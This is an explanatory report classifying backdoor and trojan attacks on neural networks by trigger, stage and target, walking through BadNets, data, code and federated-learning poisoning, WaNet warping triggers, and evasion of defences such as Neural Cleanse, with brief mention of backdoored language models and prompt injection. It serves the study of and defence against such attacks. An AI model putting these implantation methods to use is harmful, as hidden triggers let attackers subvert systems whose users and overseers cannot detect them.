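# Backdoor and trojan attacks on neural networks, classified by trigger, stage and target

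## What a backdoor is and the three questions used to sort attacks

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The response the attacker wants is called the target behaviour. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the earliest demonstrations on deep neural networks to 2017. Most early demonstrations involved image recognition. Researchers have since built backdoors into systems for speech and text, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. This report sorts attacks by three questions: what the trigger is, at which stage of the model's development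 the attacker planted the behaviour, and what the model does when triggered.

Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) illustrate a backdoor with face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. In their example, a camera at an office door matches each visitor to a list of employees. A backdoored version does this correctly until somebody wears black-framed glasses that the attacker chose beforehand. It then identifies the wearer, whoever that is, as the administrator, and the door opens. The glasses are the trigger, and the false answer "administrator" is the target behaviour.

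### Training, weights and labels

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers (here the brightness of each pixel in a photograph), multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and puts out other numbers, in this case one score per employee. The multipliers are the weights. A network can have billions of them, and nobody sets them by hand. That is the job of training: a program runs the network on many examples, compares each output with the right answer, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. For the door camera the right answer is a label, the name that goes with the photograph. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, write the step as

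w ← w − α ∇E(w)

where w stands for the weights, E for the error over the training examples, ∇E for the slope of that error as the weights change, and α for the size of the nudge. The program repeats the step until the weights settle.

Nothing in this procedure separates a lesson the owner wants from one an attacker has slipped in. Guo and colleagues make the point by splitting the quantity that training minimises into two sums:

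total error = Σ (error on clean examples) + Σ (error on poisoned examples)

Suppose the attacker adds photographs of various people in the chosen glasses, all labelled "administrator". The network can lower the first sum by recognising faces and the second by reacting to the glasses, and these goals barely conflict if the glasses are rare in the clean photographs. They would conflict if a third of the staff wore the same frames, because many clean photographs would then show people in those frames labelled with their own names. The attacker therefore needs a distinctive pair. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, makes rarity a condition for an effective trojan because a common trigger would spoil normal performance and arouse suspicion.

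The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If 50 of 5,000 photographs are poisoned, the rate is 1 per cent. The rate is distinct from the number of poisoned samples, since the same 50 photographs would make up 0.001 per cent of a collection of five million. Guo and colleagues also compute the rate within a single label, which can be quite different. If the 5,000 photographs consist of 495 clean ones of each of ten employees and 50 poisoned ones all labelled "administrator", the attacker supplies 50 of that label's 545 photographs, or about 9 per cent.

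These 50 photographs are an example of dirty-label poisoning, because the names are wrong and anyone who knows the staff could notice. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned sample has a label that looks correct to a person. The attacker might contribute real photographs of the administrator wearing the glasses. Such attacks typically need more poisoned samples, as Vassilev and colleagues note, plausibly because the network can already identify the administrator from the face and so relies less on the glasses. But they are more realistic, because the attacker only has to submit data, not control how it is labelled. The distinction is less clear for text. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that inserting the one word "no" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so even a small edit can make the old label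 wrong.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

The attacks described so far are data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the data and the victim runs the training. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure or the weights and hands over the resulting model. *Neural Trojans* describes a scenario of this kind, in which a firm that builds access-control systems buys a face recogniser from a vendor that has trained it to also accept a spy's face.

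A model poisoner can do everything a data poisoner can, and can also control how the model is trained. Guo and colleagues list the choice of training algorithm, its settings and even an error function that makes the backdoor easier to implant. In some work, the attacker changes the weights directly after training. The model poisoner can also test the backdoor before delivery and discard failed attempts. A data poisoner has to leave the samples where the victim will collect them, and can't be sure the attack will work. Experiments tend to understate this disadvantage. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows how the victim will train, which most real attackers could not count on.

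After data poisoning, the victim still has the dataset and can in principle search it for the bad samples, whereas a firm that has bought or downloaded a poisoned model may have only the weights to search. Some researchers reserve "poisoning" for tampering with data, while others also use it for tampering with models. Fendley and colleagues count this among the inconsistencies that make published attacks hard to compare.

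### The stages of a model's making

The injection stage is the point at which the attacker plants the backdoor, while the model is being made or used. The door camera has only a few such points: collecting the photographs, labeling them, training the network and installing it. A large language model goes through more steps, and more people handle it.

Developers first collect text from a vast range of websites, in volumes no one could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 520 billion weights might take 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content that later users download.

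Pre-training, the first and largest training stage, uses this text to teach the model general patterns, typically by having it predict the next token. No person writes labels, because the continuation of the text serves as the right answer, so the terms dirty-label and clean-label, which come from classification, fit this stage poorly. Mid-training follows and gives extra weight to high-quality data, such as good code or mathematics. Developers differ on where it begins and ends.

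A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on examples of good responses. In preference training, people compare two or more responses and mark the best one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the main model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model directly on the comparisons. The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as programming problems with automatic tests, which strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The datasets for SFT and preference training are tiny compared with the web text used in pre-training, but developers often source them from many human contributors, any of whom could be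 hostile.

The developer may then release a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download and train further, or may keep the weights and sell access over the internet. Before the model is deployed, somebody often compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, by rounding the weights to fewer digits or deleting the least important ones. Compression changes the weights, so it can also change the model's behaviour. Deployment connects the model to users, documents and tools. These stages can repeat, because organisations often fine-tune checkpoints that others have released.

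### Measuring a backdoor

The attacker has two aims, and each has a standard measure. Let f be the backdoored model and f₀ a model trained in the same way without poison. Let T be the trigger function, which takes an input x and returns it with the trigger added. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour:

ASR(f) = Pr[ f(T(x)) shows the target behaviour ]

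The attacker wants this close to 1. Clean performance, CP, is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. For a classifier it is plain accuracy:

CP(f) = Pr[ f(x) = y ], where y is the correct label

Here the attacker wants CP(f) ≈ CP(f₀), so that the backdoored model looks like an honest one.

An invented test set contains 100 photographs, ten of each of the ten employees, none wearing the chosen glasses. The clean model f₀ identifies 97 correctly and the backdoored model f identifies 96, so their clean performance is 0.97 and 0.96. The experimenters then edit the glasses into the 90 photographs of people other than the administrator. On these, f outputs "administrator" for 81, so the ASR is 81/90 = 0.90. f₀ does so for only one, a rate of about 0.01, which rules out the possibility that the glasses simply make everyone look like the administrator.

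The score excludes the administrator's own ten photographs, following Guo and colleagues' definition. If they were included, a model that labelled all ten correctly would gain ten successes that had nothing to do with the backdoor, and the score would rise to 91/100. This distortion is slight with ten labels but becomes serious when there are only two. If half the test set already belonged to the target label, a backdoor that flipped only half of the remaining inputs would appear to succeed 75 per cent of the time.

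The buyer of the door camera can do almost none of this, because the buyer does not know T and has no f₀. Liu and colleagues draw a comparison with hardware security, where an inspector can sometimes compare a suspect chip with a trusted "golden" one. The buyer of a neural network has no such reference, only the figure of 0.96, which looks fine. A single strange answer is not much of a clue either, since every network makes occasional mistakes.

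For models that write text, researchers have to decide what counts as showing the target behaviour. Fendley and colleagues let the success score take any value from 0 to 1, such as a rating of how toxic a reply is, and average it over the triggered inputs. Two papers may therefore report the same ASR of 0.9 but use quite different methods to score replies. Clean performance also depends on what researchers choose to measure. A model can stay fluent and still acquire a political slant, so Fendley and colleagues allow for several clean measures.

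They also define persistence, the degree to which a backdoor survives later changes to the model. If δ is the change, for instance further training on clean data, then

persistence under δ = ASR(δ(f))

Liu and colleagues made an early measurement of how re-training affects a trojan. Their network read handwritten digits, and the trigger was images of a printed "4". Re-training cut the share of trigger images that the trojan responded to from more than 99 per cent to fewer than 6 per cent, while accuracy on legitimate images fell from 98 to 96 per cent. Re-training does not always work this well. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work in which backdoors in pre-trained models survived both fine-tuning by downstream users and additional safety training.

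### Attacks that resemble backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model misclassify it. In a well-known case, a model classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for people to notice. The attacker does not change the model's weights, but exploits a weakness left by untampered training. The alteration is usually specific to one image, and finding it requires either knowledge of the model's internals or many trial queries. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, can be almost anything the attacker chooses, and the same trigger works on many inputs.

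The attack most similar to a backdoor is the universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that fools an untampered model on many inputs. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor. But the attacker has to find whatever pattern the model is weak against, and the patch usually succeeds much less often than a planted trigger.

Untriggered poisoning tampers with training, but the damage appears without a signal. Some attacks of this kind degrade the model's overall performance. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which spam filters were trained on messages full of words from legitimate mail and then flagged more legitimate mail as spam. An owner who monitors accuracy will usually notice this kind of damage. Targeted poisoning is subtler and changes the model's answers on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance.

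Prompt injection is an attack on language models in use. The attacker writes instructions into text the model will process, such as a web page or an email. This works because the developer's instructions and the untrusted text reach the model in one stream. The attack doesn't change the model's weights. An attacker could combine prompt injection with a backdoor by using a web page to deliver the trigger for a backdoor planted months earlier.

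We can sort most cases by asking whether the same model, trained without interference, would also misbehave on the same input. If so, the attack is an adversarial example or a prompt injection. If not, someone tampered with the model, and the remaining question is whether the misbehaviour depends on a trigger.

Backdoor attacks are hardest to separate from targeted poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues write that only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs at test time. This fits the glasses, which someone has to put on, but it is too strict for triggers such as a topic or a date, which occur without the attacker's help. Fendley and colleagues include such cases by letting T be the identity function, T(x) = x, so that the attacker changes nothing at test time. But a backdoor triggered by every question about one politician is then very close to targeted poisoning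 of all such questions, and which name to use is partly a matter of convention.

### Where the words come from

The terms "backdoor" and "trojan" come from computer security. According to Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Dan Edwards introduced the term "Trojan horse" and James Anderson recorded it in 1972. It meant a program that appears to offer a useful service but exploits its user's access rights. A backdoor, or trapdoor, was a hidden way around a system's normal access checks. Landwehr and colleagues list the two separately, along with the logic bomb, which is malicious code that stays inactive until some condition is met. A backdoored neural network shares features with all three, since it is a useful product with a hidden function that gives the attacker private access and responds to a signal.

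That may be why the vocabulary merged so quickly. Liu and colleagues borrowed "Trojan" from malicious circuits in computer chips and wrote of a "back door" in the same paper. "Backdoor" took hold around BadNets, another 2017 attack, while a US government programme begun in 2019 to detect such tampering is called TrojAI. The two words are now loose synonyms. The NIST glossary treats "trojan" as interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", which strictly speaking is the trigger.

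### Trigger, stage and target

The same 1994 paper provides a precedent for sorting by three questions. Landwehr and colleagues took 50 documented software flaws and recorded how each one got into the system, when it did, and where in the system it showed. They wanted to learn which parts of a system, and which phases of its life, produced the most flaws. They acknowledged that the choice of headings determines what one can learn: "A taxonomy is not simply a neutral structure for categorizing specimens." Surveys of neural backdoors have used various headings, such as the attacker's degree of control over training. The advantage of trigger, stage and target is that each bears on a decision a defender has to make.

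The trigger determines what a defender should look for. If it is a fixed mark in a fixed place, the defender can try to reconstruct it from the model by searching for a small pattern that pushes every input towards one answer, as many defences do. Vassilev and colleagues warn that triggers based on meaning, or ones that change with the input, would cause trouble for these methods, which generally assume a fixed pattern. For example, a search for odd pixels would not find a trigger that is the subject of a conversation.

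The injection stage determines whom the model's user has to trust. A backdoor added during data collection could come from the websites and contributors behind the dataset, one added during preference training from the people who compared the responses, and one in a downloaded checkpoint from whoever published it. The stage also determines how much later training the backdoor has to survive before anyone uses the model. A backdoor planted by poisoning pre-training data must survive every later stage, but one added by editing the finished weights may not have to survive any.

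Knowing the target helps a defender predict the harm and decide how much effort the defence is worth. A system at an office door might identify someone by the wrong name, while a language model might insert insecure code into a programmer's work or drop its safety restrictions for anyone who knows a certain phrase. The target also affects detection, because a wrong label is easier to check than a slightly slanted summary.

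For the door camera, the trigger is a physical object. The stage is data collection if the attacker contributed the photographs, or training if the vendor planted the backdoor. The camera's behaviour at the door would not show which. The target is a single wrong label.

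## BadNets: a sticker in the training images and a wrong label

In 2017, training a large image network could take weeks on many processors, so many users sent the job to a cloud provider or started from a model somebody else had trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in such a network. The attacker stamps a small visible mark on some of the training images, gives those images wrong labels, and trains the network on the altered data. The attack now looks crude, but many later attacks change only one part of it.

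In the main scenario, the victim sends the trainer a set of images and the design of a network (how many layers, and of what size), and receives the finished weights. The victim then tests the network on images the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The trainer can do anything during training but can't change the design. If the trainer could change it, the attack would be easy, because they could add a second network that detects the mark and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether training could fit both the normal classification and the backdoor into the design the victim had asked for.

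Gu and colleagues first attacked a network that classified handwritten digits, which had 99.5 per cent accuracy when trained on clean images. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, in a spot that was dark in every clean image. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed their labels, and put them in the dataset. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network classify one chosen digit as another. Across all 90 possible pairs, the attack success rate never fell below 99.9 per cent, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

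A poisoning rate of 10 per cent was enough to implant the backdoor. Higher rates made it more reliable but reduced performance on clean images more. Researchers now consider 10 per cent high. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tests 12 attacks against 16 defences at rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of image triggers, uses rates of 0.5 to 2 per cent because modern training sets are so large that an attacker might not control more.

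The attacker in BadNets relies mainly on a poisoned dataset but also controls the training, so the attack counts as model poisoning. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to get the error to settle. A trainer can also train many models and choose among them. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) re-ran BadNets on small photographs of ten kinds of object and kept the best of 50 models. That model scored 81.2 per cent on clean images and 10.1 per cent on triggered ones, about what guessing would achieve.

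### How the network learns the shortcut

In a made-up example, a trainer has 900 photographs of road signs, copies 100 that show stop signs, adds a yellow sticker to each copy and gives it the wrong label.

| Photographs | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, no sticker | 450 | stop |
| Speed-limit signs, no sticker | 450 | speed limit |
| Stop signs with a sticker | 100 | speed limit |

The poisoning rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10 per cent. A network that classifies by shape alone will not match the training labels on the 100 poisoned photographs, but one that also learns to give any photograph with a sticker the attacker's label will match all 1,000.

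To see how the weights get there, imagine a very simple network that computes one score and answers "stop" when the score is positive:

score = 4 × (octagon) + s × (sticker) − 2

Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With s = 0, stickers have no effect on the score. A clean stop sign scores 4 − 2 = 2 and a speed-limit sign scores −2, so the network classifies both correctly. A stop sign with a sticker also scores 2, which is an error according to the poisoned label, so training on each poisoned photograph lowers s. Clean photographs don't raise it again, because none contains a sticker and the s term is zero for all of them. The poisoned photographs also lower the weight on the octagon, but the 450 clean stop signs counteract that. Once s reaches −4, a stop sign with a sticker scores 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 and is classified as a speed-limit sign, while clean signs score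 the same as before.

Since nothing opposes the change in s, far fewer than 100 poisoned photographs might implant the backdoor, only more slowly. A real network must also learn to detect the sticker from raw pixels. Gu and colleagues saw this in their digit networks, where some first-layer filters responded specifically to the mark.

### Road signs, indoors and out

The second experiment in BadNets used a network that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The dataset had 8,612 American images. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack relabelled stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs. The attack success rate was 90.3 per cent for the square, 94.2 for the bomb and 93.7 for the flower. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3, 87.1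 and 90.2 per cent, in the same order, compared with 90.0 for a network without a backdoor.

Average accuracy does not show all the damage to performance on clean images. The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3 per cent of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3 per cent for the network without a backdoor. A victim who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

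Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. Later work gives reason for caution about this result, which comes from a single photograph. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a newer kind of detector with a patch that was always in the top left corner, then moved the patch across a grid of 144 positions. On average the attack worked about 4 per cent of the time. Changing the size of the patch also weakened the attack. To address this, they used an ordinary mug as the trigger and trained with pictures of it at various angles, sizes and positions. Gu and colleagues had already scaled the sticker to each sign, but could not adjust it for the angle of view.

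### The backdoor in a retrained network

The last experiment in *BadNets* tested whether the backdoor survives retraining. A user downloads the backdoored American sign network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes, by retraining the final three layers on clean Swedish images. The user leaves the earlier layers unchanged, a common practice because they detect shapes that are useful for any sign.

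| Accuracy on Swedish signs | Without sticker | With sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from an honest network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Adapted from the backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The sticker lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored network's by 13.3. The backdoored network did better on clean signs, so the user would have had no reason to complain. Gu and colleagues then amplified the neurons that fired only when the sticker was present. At one setting, accuracy with the sticker fell to 45.1 per cent, but accuracy on clean signs also dropped, to 68.3 per cent. The 25 per cent fall reported in the paper's abstract seems to come from this strengthened version.

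This was a fairly easy test of whether the backdoor would persist, because the user never retrained the layers that contained the sticker detector. The attacker also lost some control, since the sticker could make the American network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but the only measured effect in the Swedish network was more wrong answers.

Getting such a model to a victim looked easy. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained networks, and found 22 entries without a checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a download. One well-liked model did not match its own checksum, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. RIPPLe later showed that language models could also be attacked through downloaded pre-trained weights.

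### Which wrong answer

For a network that sorts images into classes, write y for the correct answer and t(y) for the answer the attacker wants when the trigger is present. The simplest target sends everything to one class c:

t(y) = c

The black-framed glasses that make anyone the administrator are an example. The attacker can instead send each class to a different one. In the digit experiments Gu and colleagues used

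t(y) = y + 1

so that a stamped 3 became a 4. This is more demanding, because the network still has to read the digit before it can give the right wrong answer. Yet the ASR was above 99 per cent, and the average error on clean digits was 0.48 per cent, slightly lower than the honest network's 0.50.

An attacker who only wants the network to misclassify an image can accept any wrong label, t(y) ≠ y. For the road signs, Gu and colleagues gave each stickered training image a random incorrect label. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the yellow square dropped to 1.3 per cent. A network trained on clean data scored 82.0 per cent on the same images, so the sticker alone explains little of the loss.

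The remaining option is to affect one source class and leave the others alone:

t(y) = c if y is the source class, and t(y) = y otherwise

It is hard to make a trigger work on only one class of sign. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, stamped a trigger on 200 images from a single class of German road signs, 0.5 per cent of the training data, and relabelled them as the target class. When they then put the trigger on signs of every class, the network assigned 54.6 per cent of them to the target class. It did the same with 98.7 per cent of random images that carried the trigger but belonged to no class. The toy network above has the same flaw. Its sticker term lowers the score of any sign, because nothing in the training data limited the sticker's effect to octagons.

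Tang and colleagues reduced this leak with cover images, which show signs from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. When attack images made up 2 per cent of the data and cover images 0.1 per cent, the network assigned the target label to 97 per cent of triggered images from the source class and 12.1 per cent of those from other classes. Source-specific triggers still leak in *T-Backdoor* (2026), an attack on networks that compute with timed pulses. They succeeded about 80 per cent of the time but also misfired on 27 to 41 per cent of triggered images from other classes.

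According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), most defences concentrate on triggers that work on any input, and many are ineffective against source-specific ones. Attackers therefore have a reason to make their triggers source-specific.

### Missed and invented objects

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, so it can fail in more ways than a classifier. The road-sign network was a detector, but Gu and colleagues changed only its labels. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) also attacked the boxes. They edited the annotations of poisoned images in four ways, using a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the target class. They trained two kinds of detector on two collections of everyday photographs, and also fine-tuned the backdoored detectors on clean images from another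 collection.

| Effect of the trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person appears where there is none | 10% | 95–98% | 92–94% |
| A nearby object becomes a person | 30% | 59–88% | about 18% |
| Every object in the image becomes a person | 30% | 47–76% | about 14% |
| A nearby person disappears | 20% | 55–80% | 51–63% |

For a self-driving car, the most alarming result is that the backdoored detector misses a person when the trigger pattern is present. Chan and colleagues checked whether the pattern was simply hiding part of the person by showing the same images to detectors without the backdoor, which missed fewer than 5 per cent of the people.

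The paper's abstract says that fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor, but this fits only the first and last rows of the table. Chan and colleagues give a plausible reason. The detector only has to retain the pattern to report a person who isn't there, but to label a television as a person it has to combine the pattern with the features it has learned for televisions, and the two datasets use the label "tv" differently.

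Later attacks needed less poisoned data and fewer false annotations. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) made objects appear and disappear using correct annotations and a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, and achieved an attack success rate (ASR) above 92 per cent. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that some recent backdoors cause all these failures across an entire scene at once. It adds that defences built for classifiers do not transfer to detectors because they assume one label per image.

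### A contributor who cannot see the model

The attacker in BadNets controls the training images, the network and the whole training run. Gao and colleagues treat outsourced training, data collection, training code and collaborative learning as separate points where an attacker can plant a backdoor, and researchers soon tried each of them.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, imagine an insider on a data-collection team who can add a few photographs labelled with false names. The insider knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the data. The victim trains a face recogniser on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

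The attack that needed the fewest poisoned images used one particular face as its trigger. Five slightly noisy copies of a photograph, labelled with somebody else's name, were enough to make the network give that name to the original and to new noisy copies every time in all ten trials. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5 and 97.9 per cent, against 97.8 for a network trained without the poisoned images. Because the trigger is a single face, this attack is close to targeted poisoning.

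A trigger that anyone can wear needs more poisoned images. With digitally added purple sunglasses, 57 photographs gave an ASR of about 90 per cent, and other glasses did not set off the backdoor. These photographs are only about 0.01 per cent of the dataset, but that figure makes the attack look a little more impressive than it is. The average person in the dataset has around 470 images, so the poison would make up about a tenth of the photographs under a typical target's name.

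Chen and colleagues also tried to hide the trigger from anyone inspecting the data. They blended the glasses into the training photographs at 20 per cent strength, which made them hard to see, and used them at full strength in the test. The purple sunglasses still worked with 57 photographs. With the same number, large black frames, which cover less of the face, succeeded only 7 per cent of the time. However, 577 photographs were enough for every pair of glasses they tried. WaNet later developed hidden triggers much further.

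In a small physical test, five friends posed in two pairs of real glasses, from five angles each. The attack worked only if the poisoned samples included real photographs as well as edited ones. With 40 poisoned samples, the sunglasses triggered the attack from every angle for two of the five people. With 80, the reading glasses triggered it in at least 20 per cent of each person's photographs.

Two obvious defences failed. Counting the images of each person did not expose the poisoning, because the counts were already very uneven. Discarding the 5 per cent of images furthest from the average removed none of the poisoned ones. The experiment did favour the attacker in one respect, because the poisoned photographs were made from the same collection of YouTube faces that the victim used. The insider therefore had very similar images, though no copy of the training data.

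### A supplier of training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, took away even the poisoned photographs. Their attacker contributes code to a library that the victim uses for training, and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The tampered part is the code that computes the error. Each time it receives a batch of images, it makes copies with the trigger, gives them the attacker's labels, and returns a mixture of two errors:

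reported error = a × (error on the real task) + b × (error on the backdoor task)

Choosing a and b is difficult. If b is too small, the network never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, the network performs worse on its real task. An attacker who trains the network can try different values, but one who only supplies the code has to get them right in advance, without seeing the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote code that sets the balance during training, using the gradients of the two errors.

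On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a nine-pixel pattern made a network label images "hen" 99 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 65.3 per cent with or without the backdoor. Because the code can compute any label, the target can also be a whole new task. One network read two-digit numbers correctly, but one trigger made it add the digits and another made it multiply them, each with about 95 per cent accuracy. Another network counted the faces in a photograph, but when a certain pixel was dark, its output instead encoded which of four chosen people was present, with 62 per cent accuracy. None of the target types above quite covers this last case, because the output can be a harmless number and still reveal someone's identity.

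They also backdoored a film-review classifier to label any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. This worked on 98 per cent of the test reviews, but a clean model already labelled 53 per cent of them positive, so the gain is smaller than the ASR suggests. The attacker does not have to alter the input, because reviewers supply the trigger.

Code poisoning is hard to classify as either data poisoning or model poisoning. The victim runs the training, and the stored dataset is clean because the wrong labels exist only in memory while the program runs. Searching the dataset for bad samples is therefore useless, but the malicious code can be inspected. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that popular libraries tested only the shape of the error value, not whether it was correct, and urged developers to review changes to the code that computes it. Gao and colleagues judge that code poisoning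 requires the least access of any attack route and could reach the most victims.

### One participant in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a model together without sharing their data. Phones can improve a keyboard's word suggestions this way while the messages stay on the phones. In each round a server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each one trains it on private data and returns the changes, and the server adds them up:

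G_new = G + (η/n) × Σ (L_i − G)

Here G is the shared model, L_i is participant i's version, n is the total number of participants, and η controls how far the shared model moves in each round.

A participant who only trains on poisoned data has little influence, because the honest participants' changes outweigh its own. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out that participants return weights without anyone checking how they produced them. If η/n is 1/100, the server shrinks every change a hundredfold, so a malicious participant can multiply its own change by 100 before sending it. When the model is nearly finished training, the honest changes roughly cancel out, and the updated model comes close to the attacker's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

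In the experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier, ten of them per round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label cars with some natural feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. After a single malicious contribution in one round, the attack success rate was close to 100 per cent, and accuracy on the main task did not fall. Ordinary data poisoning failed under the same conditions. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1 per cent of the participants was as effective as poisoning the data of 20 per cent. However, the backdoor was tested on only three photographs for each feature, rotated and cropped to make 1,000 images.

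In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, 8 malicious ones were enough for 50 per cent success. Data poisoning would need many more, either 400 according to the paper's introduction or 2.5 per cent of participants (about 2,000) according to its results section.

The backdoor then faded as honest participants went on training. It faded faster when the trigger was a green car than when it was a car in front of a striped wall, probably because honest participants had images more like the green cars. A backdoor lasts longer when its trigger is rare in everyone else's data because little in that data counteracts it, just as nothing counteracted the sticker weight in the toy network.

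*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice than submitting poisoned updates over many rounds, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may vanish as training continues. *FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes a defence that compares the participants' models, picks out suspicious ones, and replaces the layers where the backdoor seems to be with those of a similar, trusted participant. The server must see each participant's contribution separately to do this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already pointed out that this requirement conflicts with secure aggregation, which some federated systems use to protect privacy. Secure aggregation shows the server only the combined result, so it hides the attacker's contribution along with everyone else's.

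## WaNet: image triggers that people do not notice

Anyone who looks at a triggered BadNets image can see the sticker. Chen and colleagues also added something to the photograph, a pair of glasses, but made it fainter by blending it in. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) bend the whole image slightly instead of adding anything to it, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet pulled in several places. They argue that people are good at spotting something that doesn't belong in a picture but bad at noticing small distortions, while a network can learn to detect either.

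WaNet otherwise resembles BadNets. The attacker controls the training, warps some of the images, gives them the target label and delivers the finished model. This is dirty-label model poisoning with a different trigger function T.

### The warping field

The warping field M holds one small shift for every pixel. To fill position p in the new image, the program looks up the old image at p + M(p). That point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 10, 20, 60 and 80, and M shifts the second position half a pixel to the right, the new second pixel is halfway between 20 and 60, which is 40. The same shift would change nothing in an even patch of sky, so the changes are concentrated along edges, which curve a little.

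To make M, the attacker draws random shifts for a coarse grid of k × k points, scales them to an average size s, interpolates smoothly between them, and clips any that would reach outside the image:

M = clip( interpolate( s × normalised random k × k grid ) )

Nguyen and Tran used a grid of 4 × 4 points. The attacker draws the warping field M once and uses it for every image, both during and after training. Eight different fields gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 99.4 per cent on small photographs of objects, so the particular draw hardly matters. If the bend is too weak, however, the network treats the bent images as ordinary ones with wrong labels, and the ASR falls.

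### Why some bent images keep their correct labels

Networks trained only on clean and warped images had high clean accuracy and a high ASR, but they had learned pixel-level side effects of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran discovered this with Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest patch that pushes every image towards a given label. It found a pattern of scattered dots, and a defender could detect these side effects without knowing M.

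They therefore added a third kind of training image, which gets the bend M plus random noise and keeps its correct label. On average, 20 per cent of the images are of this kind, 10 per cent get M alone and the target label, and the rest are unchanged. The side effects now occur with correct labels too, so only M itself predicts the target. The cover images of Tang and colleagues similarly show the network what should not set off the backdoor. With this change, the networks passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets.

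| Images | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with a random bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Small photographs of objects | 94.2% | 99.6% | 93.6% |
| German road signs | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Faces, sorted by attributes | 79.0% | 99.3% | 76.7% |

The last column shows that the backdoor responds to M, not to bending in general. When the target was the next class, y + 1, the ASR was 93 to 98 per cent on the first three datasets and 78.6 per cent on faces. The low figure for faces is unsurprising because the network classified only 78.7 per cent of clean faces correctly.

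To test whether people notice the bend, Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 people and showed them 25 road signs along with a bent copy of each. The participants misjudged 28 per cent of the images, compared with at most 7.7 per cent for four older triggers, including a patch and a fake reflection. They took 38.6 per cent of the bent images for genuine, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People who knew what to look for therefore caught most of the bent images, often because a round sign was not quite round, so the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong. Someone who had not heard of the attack would presumably catch fewer, and the bend is probably harder to notice in images without the regular outlines of road signs.

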